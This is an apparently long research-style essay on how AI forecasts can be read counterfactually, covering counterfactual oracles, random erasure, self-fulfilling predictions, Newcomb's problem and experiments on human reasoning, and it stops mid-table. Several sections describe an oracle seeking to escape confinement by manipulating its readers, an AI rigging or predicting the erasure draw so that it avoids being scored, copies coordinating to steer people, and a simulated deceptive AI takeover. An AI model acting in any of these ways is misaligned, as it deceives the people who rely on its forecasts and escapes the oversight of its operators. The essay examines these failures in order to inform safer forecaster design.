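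On a backtracking reading, if the AI had written "warning", its evidence would have been different. This is a sensible way to find out what would have led the AI to warn people, but it doesn't isolate the warning's effects.

In the table, the first three rows suppose that nobody reads the forecast, and the last supposes that the forecast has a particular content.

| Correlated event | Intervention | Conditioning | Backtracking |
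|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause of the AI's data and the outcome (heat wave) | Counts, as far as the data support it | Counts, as far as the data support it | Counts, but may be absent from the imagined world |
| Cause of the forecast's going unread (storm) | Keeps the probability it had before the supposition | Becomes more likely, unless the AI knows it didn't happen | Becomes more likely, even if the AI knows it didn't happen |
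| Earlier forecasts and preparations (lorry of water) | Stay as they are | Known ones stay, and the missing newspaper is evidence about the rest | May differ, even if the AI knows about them |
| The forecast's own content ("warning") | Is not evidence | Is evidence of whatever usually lies behind such a forecast | Implies that the AI's evidence would have been different |

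## Whether erasing forecasts at random makes the readings agree

In the town, a missing newspaper is evidence of a storm because storms often stop it. Suppose the town sometimes withheld the forecast for a reason unrelated to the weather, the press or anything else that affects the shops. The AI could learn nothing about the night from a forecast that went unread for that reason, so conditioning on it would not make a storm more likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed an AI forecaster that uses a random draw to decide when a forecast is withheld.

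### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody sees

They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the system, which they call an oracle. It may be arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape its confinement, and at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it. Switching it off before anyone reads its answer would remove its incentive to manipulate people, but also its incentive to give a useful answer.

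Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle answers o.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer, usually with a small probability. Call this event E.
3. If the draw says "erase", no human ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer against it.
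4. If the draw says anything else, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting its true expectation. One such rule is −(F − o)². The expected reward for an answer is therefore

P(E) × the expected value of S(F, o) given E.

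Since P(E) is the same for every answer, it doesn't affect which answer is best. The best answer is the expected value of F given E, which for the company is 100. That remains true even if erasures are very rare and people will almost certainly read the answer.

The quality of the oracle's answers depends on what happens after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if someone tries the treatment even when the answer has been erased.

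The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the same design as supervised learning, in which erasing a forecast means choosing that occasion for training. The choice comes after the forecast, so a system that can't predict the draw can't treat training occasions differently from the rest. This is also why a draw produces better data than the town's missing newspapers. About 69% of the mornings without a newspaper follow a storm, compared with only 10% of the mornings that a draw selects.

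### A departure that breaks no law

Lewis needed miracles because he assumed that the laws of nature are deterministic. On the usual understanding of the physics, a quantum random number generator can give either result from exactly the same past. So a world in which it outputs "erase" can match ours up to the draw and still obey every law. Dorr wouldn't need a microscopically different past either. The draw also fixes where the imagined world departs from ours, so there is no need to choose between the press and the delivery van.

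In the causal model, the draw is one more background variable, with an arrow to "forecast read". Call it D, and let U stand for all the other background variables that affect the outcome Y. Two assumptions are enough to make conditioning and intervening agree:

- D is independent of U.
- When D is "erase", nobody reads the forecast, and D affects Y in no other way.

Let Y(u) be the outcome that the equations produce from background u when nobody reads the forecast. Then

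P(Y = y | D = erase)
= the sum of P(u | D = erase) over every u for which Y(u) = y
= the sum of P(u) over every u for which Y(u) = y
= P(Y = y | do(forecast read = no)).

The first step holds because nobody reads the forecast after an erasure, so the outcome must be Y(u). P(u) can replace P(u | D = erase) because u is independent of D. The last step follows from the definition of an intervention.

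The AI can add evidence about the weather or the press to every line, as long as that evidence doesn't depend on the draw. By lunchtime, residents who read the warning know that the draw didn't result in an erasure, so conditioning on an erasure gives 0 / 0 again, although Pearl's three steps still work. The readings therefore agree for forecasts made before anyone knows the result of the draw, but not for explanations given afterwards.

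In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) simplified the design so that it needs no reward. The system predicts the next observation as if it had just received a special message announcing an erasure. He requires that no information leaks out, meaning that after the message, the probability of each possible observation doesn't depend on what the system predicted. This rules out loops, but it doesn't ensure that conditioning and intervening agree. The town's missing newspapers meet his requirement, since the forecast in a newspaper that nobody received makes no difference. But conditioning on a missing newspaper still gives a different answer from intervening, because storms are so common on those mornings.

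### An erasure device for the town

Suppose the town installs a device that makes a random draw each evening after the AI has produced its forecast. With probability 0.001, the device signals the newspaper to leave the forecast out. Storms and breakdowns remain as common as before.

If the AI conditions on "the draw said erase", the storm keeps its probability of 0.1 and the chance that the shops run out is 0.24, as it is under an intervention. If the AI conditions on "nobody read the forecast", the device makes almost no difference:

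1. People read the forecast only if there is no storm, no breakdown and no erasure. That has probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.999 = 0.854, so the chance that nobody reads it is 0.146.
2. Given that nobody reads it, the chance of a storm is 0.1 / 0.146, or about 0.686.
3. The chance that the shops run out is 0.686 × 0.6 + 0.314 × 0.2, or about 0.474.

Without the device, the answer was 0.476. Even if the town erased half its forecasts, conditioning on "nobody read it" would still give 0.27.

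| What the AI knows | Conditioning on "nobody read it" | Conditioning on "the draw said erase" | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the weather nor the state of the press | 0.474 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| The press works | 0.596 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| The night is clear | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The press works and the night is clear | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The same, and the draw said "print" | Undefined | Undefined | 0.20 |

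Random erasure does help in the fourth row, where conditioning on "nobody read it" used to be undefined. Once the AI has ruled out a storm and a breakdown, only the draw could have kept people from reading. Even a very small chance of erasure makes the conditioning defined, as long as the AI doesn't yet know the result of the draw.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the oracle's answer as the expected value of F "given that its output is never read". That is accurate in their setting, where only an erasure keeps people from reading the output. In the town, the forecast also goes unread on other mornings without a newspaper. If the town scored the AI on every morning when nobody read the forecast, the AI would learn to answer 0.474. To get 0.24, the town must score it only on mornings when the draw came up "erase".

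Measuring how much a forecast changes the outcome requires the same care. Armstrong suggests comparing the system's predictions with and without the erasure message. If the town compared against all its unread mornings, the storms would raise the baseline and hide some of the panic buying.

Backtracking agrees with the non-backtracking reading only if the supposition changes the draw. Consider an AI that knows the night was clear, the press worked and the draw said "print", with a stability of 0.8 as before. Supposing that nobody read the forecast gives 0.467, because storms are a hundred times as common as erasures, so a storm is still the most likely explanation. If closeness were measured by counting changes, a storm, a breakdown and an erasure would get equal weight, and the answer would be about 0.33. Supposing that the draw said "erase" gives 0.208. To get exactly 0.20, the designer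 also has to hold the weather fixed.

So the second resident can accept the random draw without giving up any principle. If the newspaper leaves out the forecast because of a draw, the absence has an ordinary cause unrelated to storms. But the resident would still want the storm included when someone asks what would have happened if nobody had read the forecast.

### When people ignore a powerful predictor

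*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a more alarming version of the storm. People don't normally ignore a powerful predictor, so if they did, something strange would probably be going on. A model prompted to simulate such a world might predict that a deceptive AI had already taken over.

This could distort the text a model predicts as well as the probabilities. Developers might ask such a model to predict what a researcher will write next year, hoping to use the research. If the model infers that a deceptive AI controls the imagined world, it may produce what that AI would write, and the developers would read it in the real world.

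The proposed remedy is for people to commit in advance to ignoring the model's output if a true random number generator, such as a quantum one, produces a certain number. The model should have evidence that they made this commitment, or were at least willing to, so that the commitment itself isn't unexpected. They then condition the model on the generator having produced that number. A deceptive AI can't influence a truly random result, so the number should not be evidence that such an AI exists.

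The difficulty is that the model has to infer that the number was random. Developers can condition a predictive model only on an observation, such as a record of the draw, and the model infers what probably produced that record. A deceptive AI might have hacked the generator, or persuaded people that an ordinary program was a quantum device. The authors therefore expect the record to raise the model's probability that a deceptive AI is at work.

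By the definition of conditional probability, learning of an erasure can multiply the probability of any other event by at most 1 / P(E), where P(E) is the probability of an erasure. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance that someone has rigged the generator to output "erase" every time. If an honest generator outputs "erase" once in a thousand draws, a record of an erasure raises the chance of rigging to about one in a thousand. If an honest generator does so once in a million draws, the chance rises to about one half. Frequent erasures are much safer in this respect than rare ones, though they also leave people with fewer answers.

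*Conditioning Predictive Models* also raises a concern about the people inside the imagined world. They see the generator produce a very unlikely number, which would be certain to appear if they were in a simulation of exactly this situation. They might conclude that they are in one and behave differently. Erasing forecasts more often would help with this too, because the number would be less surprising.

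Erasing forecasts more often does not address the problem that the authors consider more serious, which is that other predictors may anticipate what this one would have said. The authors remain "generally pessimistic" about conditioning on people ignoring the output, and are somewhat more hopeful about imagining worlds without powerful AI systems.

### Predictable draws and noticeable gaps

Most computers calculate their random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed and the program can work out every number. For an AI that knows neither, such a draw works as well as a quantum one, and 0.24 is still the right answer.

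An AI that could work out the draw, however, would know when its answer was not going to be erased, and that its reward would then be zero whatever it said. It would have a reason to be accurate only when nobody was going to read the forecast. Nothing would constrain the forecasts that people did read, and the no-influence question was supposed to remove that freedom.

It would be worse still if the AI could influence the draw, for instance because the program seeds it with the exact time the answer arrives. Under the rule −(F − o)², a scored answer gets at most zero and an unscored one always gets zero, so the AI would do best to avoid being scored whenever it was unsure. If stormy evenings are harder to forecast, too few of the erased mornings would then be followed by storms, and the draw would no longer be independent of the weather.

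A seed also matters on a backtracking reading. If Tuesday's draw had come out differently, the seed would have had to be different, and so perhaps would every other draw made from it. Monday's forecast might then have gone unread too, leaving more bottles on the shelves. With one erasure in a thousand, this is too unlikely to affect the water forecast noticeably. Someone using Lewis's small miracles can ignore the possibility, because a stray fault in the computer just before Tuesday's draw would not change Monday's.

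Even a random draw can affect the shops if people notice it. For example, residents who find a blank space where the forecast should be might get nervous and buy extra water. The draw is still independent of the weather, so conditioning on "erase" still agrees with setting the draw to "erase". But both now describe what happens when the blank space makes residents nervous, and the town wanted to know what happens when they are calm. The newspaper could reduce the effect by filling the space with an unrelated advertisement.

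People who notice an erasure may also ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the outcome used for scoring would then include people's reactions to the new answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that the rule would hold in practice, since operators want answers to all their questions and could rephrase one whose answer was erased. They also point out that answers to different questions are often connected. If the town erased the water forecast but printed the same AI's forecast of a run on candles, many readers would draw conclusions about water from it.

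In the comments on *Oracle paper*, the forum post that announced the design, a reader proposed having the oracle assume that the draw will erase *all* its future answers, so that it wouldn't matter whether anyone asked again. The reply was that this world is extremely improbable, and that its user would probably be very frustrated and behave accordingly. If one answer in a thousand is erased, the probability of ten erasures in a row is one in 10³⁰. By the arithmetic above, almost any strange explanation could become likely in a world that improbable.

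### Designs since 2023

Most later proposals do not erase forecasts at random. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has several predictors compete in a zero-sum contest. Steering people towards a more predictable outcome would make forecasting easier for every predictor, so none would gain an advantage.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* returned to the assumption that someone deletes the answer, but did not say why they would. Using a known random draw to decide whether to delete it would fit that proposal well, because the draw would give the deletion a harmless cause and the positive probability the proposal needs.

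Bengio and colleagues don't need a random draw for either purpose. Their predictor is supposed to model interventions directly, and its training run doesn't use anything that happens after it releases a prediction. Developers can record those outcomes, but only as ordinary data for a later run.

Still, people can check the result of a draw, which they can't do with an intervention that exists only inside a model. If the town's no-influence forecasts are right, the shops should run out on about 24% of the mornings when the draw erases the forecast. If the draw erases one forecast in a thousand, the town would have to wait about 270 years for a hundred such mornings. At one in ten, it would wait less than three years, but it would go without a forecast one day in ten.

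## Other forecasters and copies of the same forecaster

A random draw can keep people from reading one AI's forecast, but they may still read another's. Suppose a bank's AI and a magazine's AI both forecast the profit of the company with a baseline of 100. If people read at least one forecast, the profit is 70 plus 0.6 times the average of the forecasts they read. If they read neither, it is 100.

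Each AI has to say what the company would earn if nobody read *its* forecast. The bank's AI therefore assumes that investors see only the magazine's forecast, and the magazine's AI assumes that they see only the bank's. If the bank's forecast is b and the magazine's is m, then

b = 70 + 0.6m and m = 70 + 0.6b.

Replacing m in the equation for b gives b = 112 + 0.36b, so b and m are both 175. Each AI has answered its question correctly, but their shared answer is the self-consistent forecast that the question was meant to avoid. People read 175 in both places, and the company earns 175. If nobody had read either forecast, it would have earned 100.

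Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem using two oracles, one from OpenAI and one from DeepMind, that both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores its own influence but takes into account that people will read the other's forecast, so each adjusts to the other. If the magazine's AI started at 100, their answers would climb towards 175, just as a single AI's corrections to its published forecast do. Adding more forecasters doesn't help, because removing one of many forecasts changes very little.

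The founder of the startup has a harder problem than the company, because several forecasts are self-consistent in her case. If she and her investors consult two AIs, both could forecast 0.1 or both could forecast 0.9, and in either case each forecast would be correct given the other. The no-influence question therefore lacks the single right answer it was supposed to have.

Rubi and Johannes conclude that such a pair can settle only on a self-consistent forecast. That is true for the company but not in general. The epidemic where distancing always works has no self-consistent forecast, but two AIs can still settle if one is certain of many infections and the other is certain of few. If policymakers read only the alarming forecast, they impose distancing and few people fall ill, as the other AI predicted. If they read only the reassuring forecast, they do nothing and many people fall ill,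 as the other AI predicted. Each AI is right about what would happen if its own forecast had no effect, but the policymakers get two contradictory forecasts.

### Which readings remove the other forecast

The bank's AI should answer differently if the magazine's forecast might have gone unread too. Let s be the probability of that in the imagined world. Then

b = s × 100 + (1 − s) × (70 + 0.6m).

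If the magazine's AI reasons in the same way, both forecasts come to (70 + 30s) / (0.4 + 0.6s). The readings differ in the value they give to s:

| What each AI supposes | s | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An intervention keeps people from reading its own forecast | 0 | 175 |
| Its own forecast is unread, and half the time the cause affects both forecasts | 0.5 | 121 |
| An intervention keeps people from reading either forecast | 1 | 100 |

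Setting "bank's forecast read" to "no" has no effect on the magazine's readers, and neither does a small miracle that crashes the bank's website. On a backtracking reading, the answer depends on why nobody read the bank's forecast. If the website crashed for ordinary reasons, people still read the magazine. If people had stopped trusting all AI forecasts, they would have ignored both, and backtracking gives 100 only in that case.

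Even that 100 is doubtful, because people who stop trusting forecasts usually have a reason. Perhaps the AIs failed to predict a recession, in which case the imagined world contains a recession and the company earns less than 100. Backtracking has then removed the magazine's forecast but added a recession, which acts much like the storm.

If the antecedent mentions the magazine's forecast, a non-backtracking reading removes the forecast without also supposing a recession. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle after an erasure because they want an answer to this wider question. If the first oracle predicted that a second would be asked, it would report what to expect when only its own answer goes unread.

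The same distinction affects how the bank and the magazine should use random draws. If each uses a separate draw to erase one forecast in a thousand, people can nearly always read the magazine's forecast when the bank has erased its own, and both AIs learn to forecast 174.8. If a single draw erases both forecasts, they learn to forecast 100. The two competitors would have to agree to share a draw, and the arrangement would not work if a third forecaster stayed out.

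### How many forecasters to imagine away

If naming two forecasts is better than naming one, the antecedent could name every forecast that might affect the company. In a causal model, this only requires setting more variables to "no".

A wider antecedent is more dangerous if the system conditions on it. A single unread forecast has many ordinary explanations, but if nobody is reading any forecast from anyone, the likely explanations are all drastic, such as the disasters that *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns about.

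Lewis's small miracles have the same problem here as with the thousand devices on Nixon's cable. The smallest miracle that keeps people from reading a thousand forecasts might be one that brings down the internet, and a company's profit without the internet would be a poor estimate of its normal profit.

So a wide antecedent works best with interventions, but it still has drawbacks, because a world without forecasters may be very unlike ours. Rubi and Johannes doubt that anyone can say exactly which forecasters to remove. Automated trading systems also make predictions, and people can create self-fulfilling prophecies without any technology, as in asset bubbles. For some questions, removing the forecasters also removes what the question is about. Rubi and Johannes think that researchers in a world without AI systems might still produce useful safety research, but not good policies for delaying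 the deployment of very capable AI. A wide antecedent would also be useless for forecasting the profits of a company that sells AI forecasts.

People in a world without an oracle might also build one. Rubi and Johannes imagine a single oracle that forecasts as if it didn't exist. When someone asks it an important question, it infers that people want an oracle's answer, so it predicts they will build another oracle. That oracle would also forecast as if it didn't exist, and so on. The answers pass back along the chain until they reach a self-consistent forecast, even though the real world contains only one oracle. Assuming that nobody can build oracles would stop this, but it would make the imagined world even less like ours. Developers also couldn't train a system on outcomes from such a world, because they can't produce any.

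Rubi and Johannes suggest filling the gap with a simpler forecaster that always gives the same answer. If investors in the imagined world read a forecast of 90, the company earns 124, and if they read 100, it earns 130. Fixing the forecast gives one right answer, but whoever picks the forecast also determines the result, so the AI must have no influence over that choice.

For a question like next year's profit, a moderate antecedent seems best. It would cover the forecasts of that profit that people are likely to read and leave everything else in place. It would miss some indirect influence, such as that of a forecast about the company's main supplier, but designers could at least check the answers with a shared draw.

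### An oracle that ignores its own effects

Rubi and Johannes would prefer a "consequence-blind" oracle, one that doesn't consider the effects of its forecast at all. Asking about an imaginary world is not enough to make an oracle consequence-blind. Someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman knows that the fight is fictional, but may still choose the answer that impresses their friends. An oracle could likewise choose its description of the no-effect world to change the real one.

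They equate consequence-blindness with following a "lonely" version of causal decision theory. Causal decision theory says to choose an action by what it would bring about. The lonely version, set out in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, removes any influence on other agents:

1. The system starts with an ordinary causal model, including how others react to it.
2. Before it decides, it finds every path from its own decision to another agent's decision, or to one of its own later decisions, and cuts the last link.
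3. It replaces the missing reactions with an average, based on what it expected itself to do before it began deciding.

If the company's only forecaster followed this rule, it would cut the link in its model from its forecast to the investors' decisions. Investors in the model would react to the forecast it had *expected* to give instead of the one it is considering. If it had expected to say 100, it would answer 130, which is 70 plus 0.6 times 100. If it had correctly predicted its own answer, that answer would be 175, the only number equal to 70 plus 0.6 times itself.

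So a lonely forecaster has no reason to steer the investors, but it may still announce the self-consistent forecast. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* reports that the system's expectations about itself made no difference in the problems it examined, but that they can matter when the system and an agent it would normally influence both affect the same thing. This is true of the company, where the forecast and the investors both affect the forecast's accuracy. Making the bank's AI lonely also doesn't remove the magazine's forecast, but only makes the AI treat that forecast as something it can't affect.

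The same post admits that a lonely system would have no reason to ask someone to open a door, because it wouldn't expect the request to have any effect. The system also needs to recognise which parts of its model are agents. If it represented investors as a mechanical "demand for shares", it would cut nothing and could manipulate them as before. Rubi and Johannes think a consequence-blind oracle would be ideal for safety, but they don't know how to train one.

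### When the other forecaster is a copy

Now suppose the bank and the magazine run the same program on the same data, so their forecasts always match. Under the supposition "nobody read my forecast", both copies still forecast 175, because whether people visit the bank's website doesn't affect what the program computed.

The supposition "my forecast was different" is less simple. Suppose both copies forecast 100, so the company earns 130. If we intervene to make the bank's copy forecast 200, the magazine's copy still forecasts 100, so the average is 150 and the profit is 160. On a backtracking reading, the program or its data must have been different for the bank's copy to forecast 200, so the magazine's copy forecasts 200 as well. The profit is then 190, even if nothing else about the company changes.

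This affects designs that search for a self-consistent forecast by asking what would happen if the system output q. If the bank's copy holds the magazine's forecast at 100, the search gives 143. But the magazine's copy runs the same search, so both publish 143 and the company earns about 156. To find a forecast that will be right once both have published it, designers have to set both outputs to q, which gives 175.

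Backtracking from one copy to another can also give an AI a reason to manipulate people. Rubi and Johannes describe an event that has an 80% chance if people read a forecast of 80%, and a 30% chance if they read a forecast of 30%. Both forecasts are accurate, but if the penalty for error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the average penalty is lower at 80% (0.16) than at 30% (0.21).

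Suppose people read only the copy's forecast, which the AI expects to be 30%. If the AI holds that forecast fixed, it does best by saying 30% too, because saying 80% would bring an average penalty of 0.46. If it backtracks, it reasons that had it said 80%, its copy would have said 80% too, and the average penalty would have been only 0.16. It therefore says 80%, and so does its copy. The AI could thus steer people towards the more predictable outcome even though nobody reads its own forecast.

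Rubi and Johannes call an oracle that considers such connections "acausal", and expect it to be more capable of slow, subtle manipulation in cooperation with its past and future copies. Rewarding each forecast separately may not prevent this, because the oracle could accept a worse score on one forecast if its willingness to do so is evidence that its copies will do the same for it. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce causal oracles by default, but a clever acausal oracle would behave the same as a causal one on training data that its forecasts couldn't affect.

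### Newcomb's problem

An AI that backtracks to its copy treats its own choice as evidence of something the choice doesn't cause. Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it, you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. The opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor forecast that you would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that you would take both.

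*Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* uses a version in which the opaque box has a 99% chance of containing the million if you take it alone, and a 1% chance if you take both. If you treat your choice as evidence of what's in the box, you should expect $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. But the money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both.

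The disagreement can be framed as one about whether the prediction would have been different if you had chosen otherwise. On a non-backtracking reading of this counterfactual, the prediction would have been the same, so taking both boxes is better. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed this solution in a letter to Lewis in 1972. On a backtracking reading, the predictor would have foreseen the other choice, so people who take one box can expect to be rich.

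Terence Horgan defended the backtracking reading in 1981. Lewis had allowed that some special contexts call for backtracking, and Horgan argued that Newcomb's problem is one of them. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) traces how the argument developed. The argument's main idea is that you know the prediction will almost certainly match your choice, even without any evidence about which choice you will make. On the non-backtracking reading, if you made the choice the predictor didn't expect, the predictor would have been wrong. Horgan held that you can reasonably disregard worlds where that happens, which leaves only the worlds where you get a million dollars from taking one box or a thousand from taking both.

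Horgan also argued that, if the predictor is perfect, it is in your power to take one box or both but not to make the prediction false, so you can't take both and find the million. A two-boxer can reply that, whatever the opaque box contains, taking both gives the better of the two outcomes in your power. In the end, Horgan could not show that one-boxing is the only rational choice, and he called the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason".

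Causal decision theorists reply that even someone who takes one box and wins $1 million would have had $1,000 more by taking both. They say that if one-boxers end up richer, it is because the predictor rewards irrational people. They can accept that it would be wise, before the prediction is made, to become the kind of person who takes one box. They also need the non-backtracking reading for their theory in general. Gallow says that causal decision theory relies on counterfactuals that hold fixed everything that is causally independent of the choice.

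*Two-boxing is irrational* grants that causal theorists can stipulate this reading, but denies that it helps them. On that reading, a two-boxer's aim is to get more than they *would* have got from one box. The paper argues that such an aim can justify a choice only if it leads to some aim about what will actually happen, such as ending up with more than a million. Once two-boxers have decided to take both boxes, they expect the opaque box to be empty. Their only remaining aim about what will actually happen is to get more than nothing, which taking one box would also achieve.

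Carlson (1998) reports in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that the philosopher John Martin Fischer disagreed that the answer depends on backtracking. Fischer argued that two-boxers could accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still take both boxes, because they would get $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contained. Carlson thinks this argument fails.

### What carries over to a forecaster

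In *Critical Notice* (2001), Fischer defends taking both boxes if the predictor never errs but could, and only one if it *cannot* err. Jordan Howard Sobel, whose book Fischer is reviewing, would not take only one box even for that reason. A similar distinction applies to forecasters. Two AIs from different developers that have always agreed could still disagree tomorrow, whereas two copies of a deterministic program with the same data can't disagree unless a computer malfunctions.

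When two computers run the same program on the same data, we can know that their outputs will match before we know either output. This also gives Horgan a reply to thiagovscoelho, who argues that you can't know that a prediction will match your choice without evidence about the choice. According to thiagovscoelho, if some mechanism guaranteed the match regardless of your deliberation, you would have no real choice, and if your deliberation made a difference, it could break the match. But the computers' deliberation can't break the match, because both carry out the same deliberation. One could still deny that a program makes choices, but the question of what to hold fixed arises for its forecasts anyway.

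Horgan's case for backtracking is weaker for a forecaster than for someone facing two boxes. The main reason for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. A forecaster gets a better score instead of more money, and the AI that said 80% got a better score by steering people. Designers who want to prevent this should have the AI hold its copies' forecasts fixed when it decides what to report, even if they would take one box themselves.

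To find out what happens when every copy publishes the same number, they need a different supposition. They can intervene on the program's output wherever it runs. *Functional decision theory* evaluates choices in roughly this way. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, notes that the theory recommends staying silent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin, where two people who think alike must each decide whether to betray the other. Causal decision theory recommends betrayal because one twin's silence doesn't cause the other's.

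For the company, setting the output of both copies to 200 gives a profit of 190. Full backtracking could give a higher profit, because a program that output 200 might have received data showing stronger sales.

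## How people and language models understand the question

A designer can specify a reading by writing do(forecast read = no), but someone who types "What would happen if nobody read this forecast?" leaves the choice to the system that answers. The obvious policy is for the system to interpret the question as most people would. Psychologists have studied how people interpret such questions since at least 2002, mostly using invented machines and puzzles, and their results depend a great deal on how they ask.

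### The same machine, opposite answers

Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, gave 238 students at the University of Texas one of two versions of a short puzzle. In the causal version, A causes B and C, each of those causes D, and D definitely occurred. Students were asked whether D would still have occurred if B had not, and whether A would have occurred. Someone who keeps the past fixed answers yes to both, because A still happens and causes D through C. Someone who backtracks answers no to both, reasoning that if B had not occurred, A would not have occurred, and so neither would C or D.

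Of the students, 80% said yes about D and 79% said yes about A. Sloman and Lagnado report the same figures in a longer 2005 article, which later studies usually cite. In the other version of the puzzle, which used "if A then B" instead of "A causes B", only 36% thought that A would still hold. So the students kept A in place mainly when they took the connection to be causal, and not just because they were reluctant to change their minds about it.

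The psychologists Lance Rips and Brian Edwards then found nearly the reverse, using imaginary devices with the same four-part structure. When every link was certain, almost all their participants said that if component B had not operated, A would not have operated either. In *Back on track* (2013), Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado repeated the experiment online with 40 people and got similar results. For a device in which D needed both B and C, 24 people backtracked and 8 said A and C would still have operated.

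Gerstenberg and colleagues suspected that the order of the questions explained the conflict. Sloman and Lagnado always asked about the outcome, D, before the cause, A. Rips and Edwards let people choose their own order, and most started with A. So in a second experiment with 320 people, Gerstenberg and colleagues fixed the order and locked each answer before the next question appeared. Each person saw one device and imagined that B had been in the opposite state.

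| Order of questions | Backtracked in every answer | Left A and C unchanged | Fitted neither pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first (A, C, D) | 36 of 160 | 42 of 160 | 82 of 160 |
| Outcome first (D, C, A) | 15 of 160 | 68 of 160 | 77 of 160 |

Asking about the cause first more than doubled the number of consistent backtrackers and also changed people's answers about the outcome. For a working device that needed only B or C, the average answer about D was 0.5 when the question about D came first and 0 when it came last, on a scale from −1 (would not have operated) to 1 (would have operated).

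Non-backtracking was the more common of the two patterns in both groups, which gives some support to the first resident of the town. But about half the participants gave answers that fit neither theory, so neither seems to describe how people in general understand these questions. Gerstenberg and colleagues think that people work through a device piece by piece. If they have just said that D would still operate, they need C to be running, which gives them a reason to keep A running. If they start with A, they have to explain immediately why B stopped.

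Khoo's account of context suggests a similar effect, since mentioning an earlier event makes listeners imagine an earlier departure from actual history. In the town example, asking "Would there have been a storm?" before asking about the water would probably lead to more answers about the water that include a storm.

### What sends people back to the cause

Small changes of wording also affect people's answers. Sloman and Lagnado told 78 students at Brown University about rocketships in which component A causes component B to operate. When asked what would happen if B "were not operating", 68% of the students said that A would still operate. When asked about B being "prevented from operating", 89% said so. Hardly anyone thought that B would run without A, so the students had understood the direction of causation.

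Rips and Edwards found a similar difference between saying that a component had "failed" and that it had "not operated", with less backtracking after "failed". Both "failed" and "prevented" suggest where the problem is, whereas "not operated" leaves people to find a reason themselves, as does "nobody read the forecast".

People backtrack more from an observation than from an intervention. Lucas and Kemp described a mouse in which hormone A had caused hormone B, which had caused hormone C. They analysed the answers of 64 people who passed some comprehension checks. Participants were more likely to say that A would still have been present if a special diet had prevented B than if they had *observed* B to be absent. But some backtracking remained in the diet case.

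People sometimes fail to hold even unrelated facts fixed. In another of these experiments, a mouse had two rare hormones, neither of which affected the other. On average, participants put the chance that one hormone would still be there at 0.72 if the diet had removed the other, and at 0.53 if they had observed the other to be missing. This looks like the heat wave that might vanish from the imagined world for no good reason. The figures probably exaggerate the effect, because answers on this scale evidently drift towards the middle. Lucas and Kemp converted confidence ratings into probabilities, and a separate group who knew only that the hormone was rare, which people took to mean about one mouse in ten, still put the chance that it would be there after the diet at 0.46.

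The strength of the causal links also matters. Rips found in 2010 that people's answers depended on how common the possible causes were, how they combined, and whether they always produced their effects. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann, in *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2012), asked 58 students about three balls. Ball C moves 90% of the time when A moves, but only 10% of the time when B moves, and on this occasion all three had moved. The students rated whether A and B would have moved if C had not, on a scale from 0 (definitely no) to 10 (definitely yes). The average was 3.36 for A and 6.13 for B. An intervention on C would have left both balls moving, so both answers should have been 10.

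Dehghani and colleagues attribute this to a search for an explanation. If the supposition would be surprising given its causes, people change the cause that best accounts for it, and go back only until the surprise is tolerable. They tested this with a story about an overloaded lifeboat. The captain decides to search for a missing child, the crew find her, and her weight sinks the boat. Asked whether the crew would have found her if the boat had not sunk, 36 students gave an average answer of 4.5. Asked whether the captain would have decided to search, they averaged 6.2. So they were more willing to suppose that the crew had not found the child than that the captain had not decided to search.

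The same might happen with the newspaper. A storm stops it by cutting the power, so a resident who thinks of the power cut could imagine one on a clear night without considering what caused it. Whether the answer includes the storm may therefore depend on whether the question mentions electricity.

People also find some facts easier to imagine away than others, regardless of what those facts explain. In another story, an exam candidate changes one answer at the last minute, leaves another alone, and gets both wrong. Students asked to suppose that the candidate had received a top grade more readily imagined the first answer left unchanged than the second one changed. This result is less reliable because the test statistic printed in the paper is too small for the reported significance. If it holds, and an official had almost cancelled the town's forecast that evening, residents might think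 of the cancellation before they thought of a storm.

### A hidden fault instead of a storm

Lucas and Kemp's model covers both readings. Across their experiments, it fitted people's answers best with a stability of 0.53, meaning that a background variable has about an even chance of keeping its actual value. As with the town's missing newspaper, the answer depends heavily on whether the premise counts as an intervention or an observation. If someone cooks bacon on 90% of mornings and stability is 0.5, the chance that there would still have been bacon is 0.95 if someone had disabled the smoke alarm, but 0.49 if the alarm had simply been silent.

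This model doesn't explain why the order of questions matters. Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026), added the assumption that people often treat their earlier answers as facts about the imagined world. They fitted four models to the answers of the 320 participants in the experiment on question order, and checked each model on conditions left out of the fitting. A lower score is better:

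| Model | Carries earlier answers forward | Ignores earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
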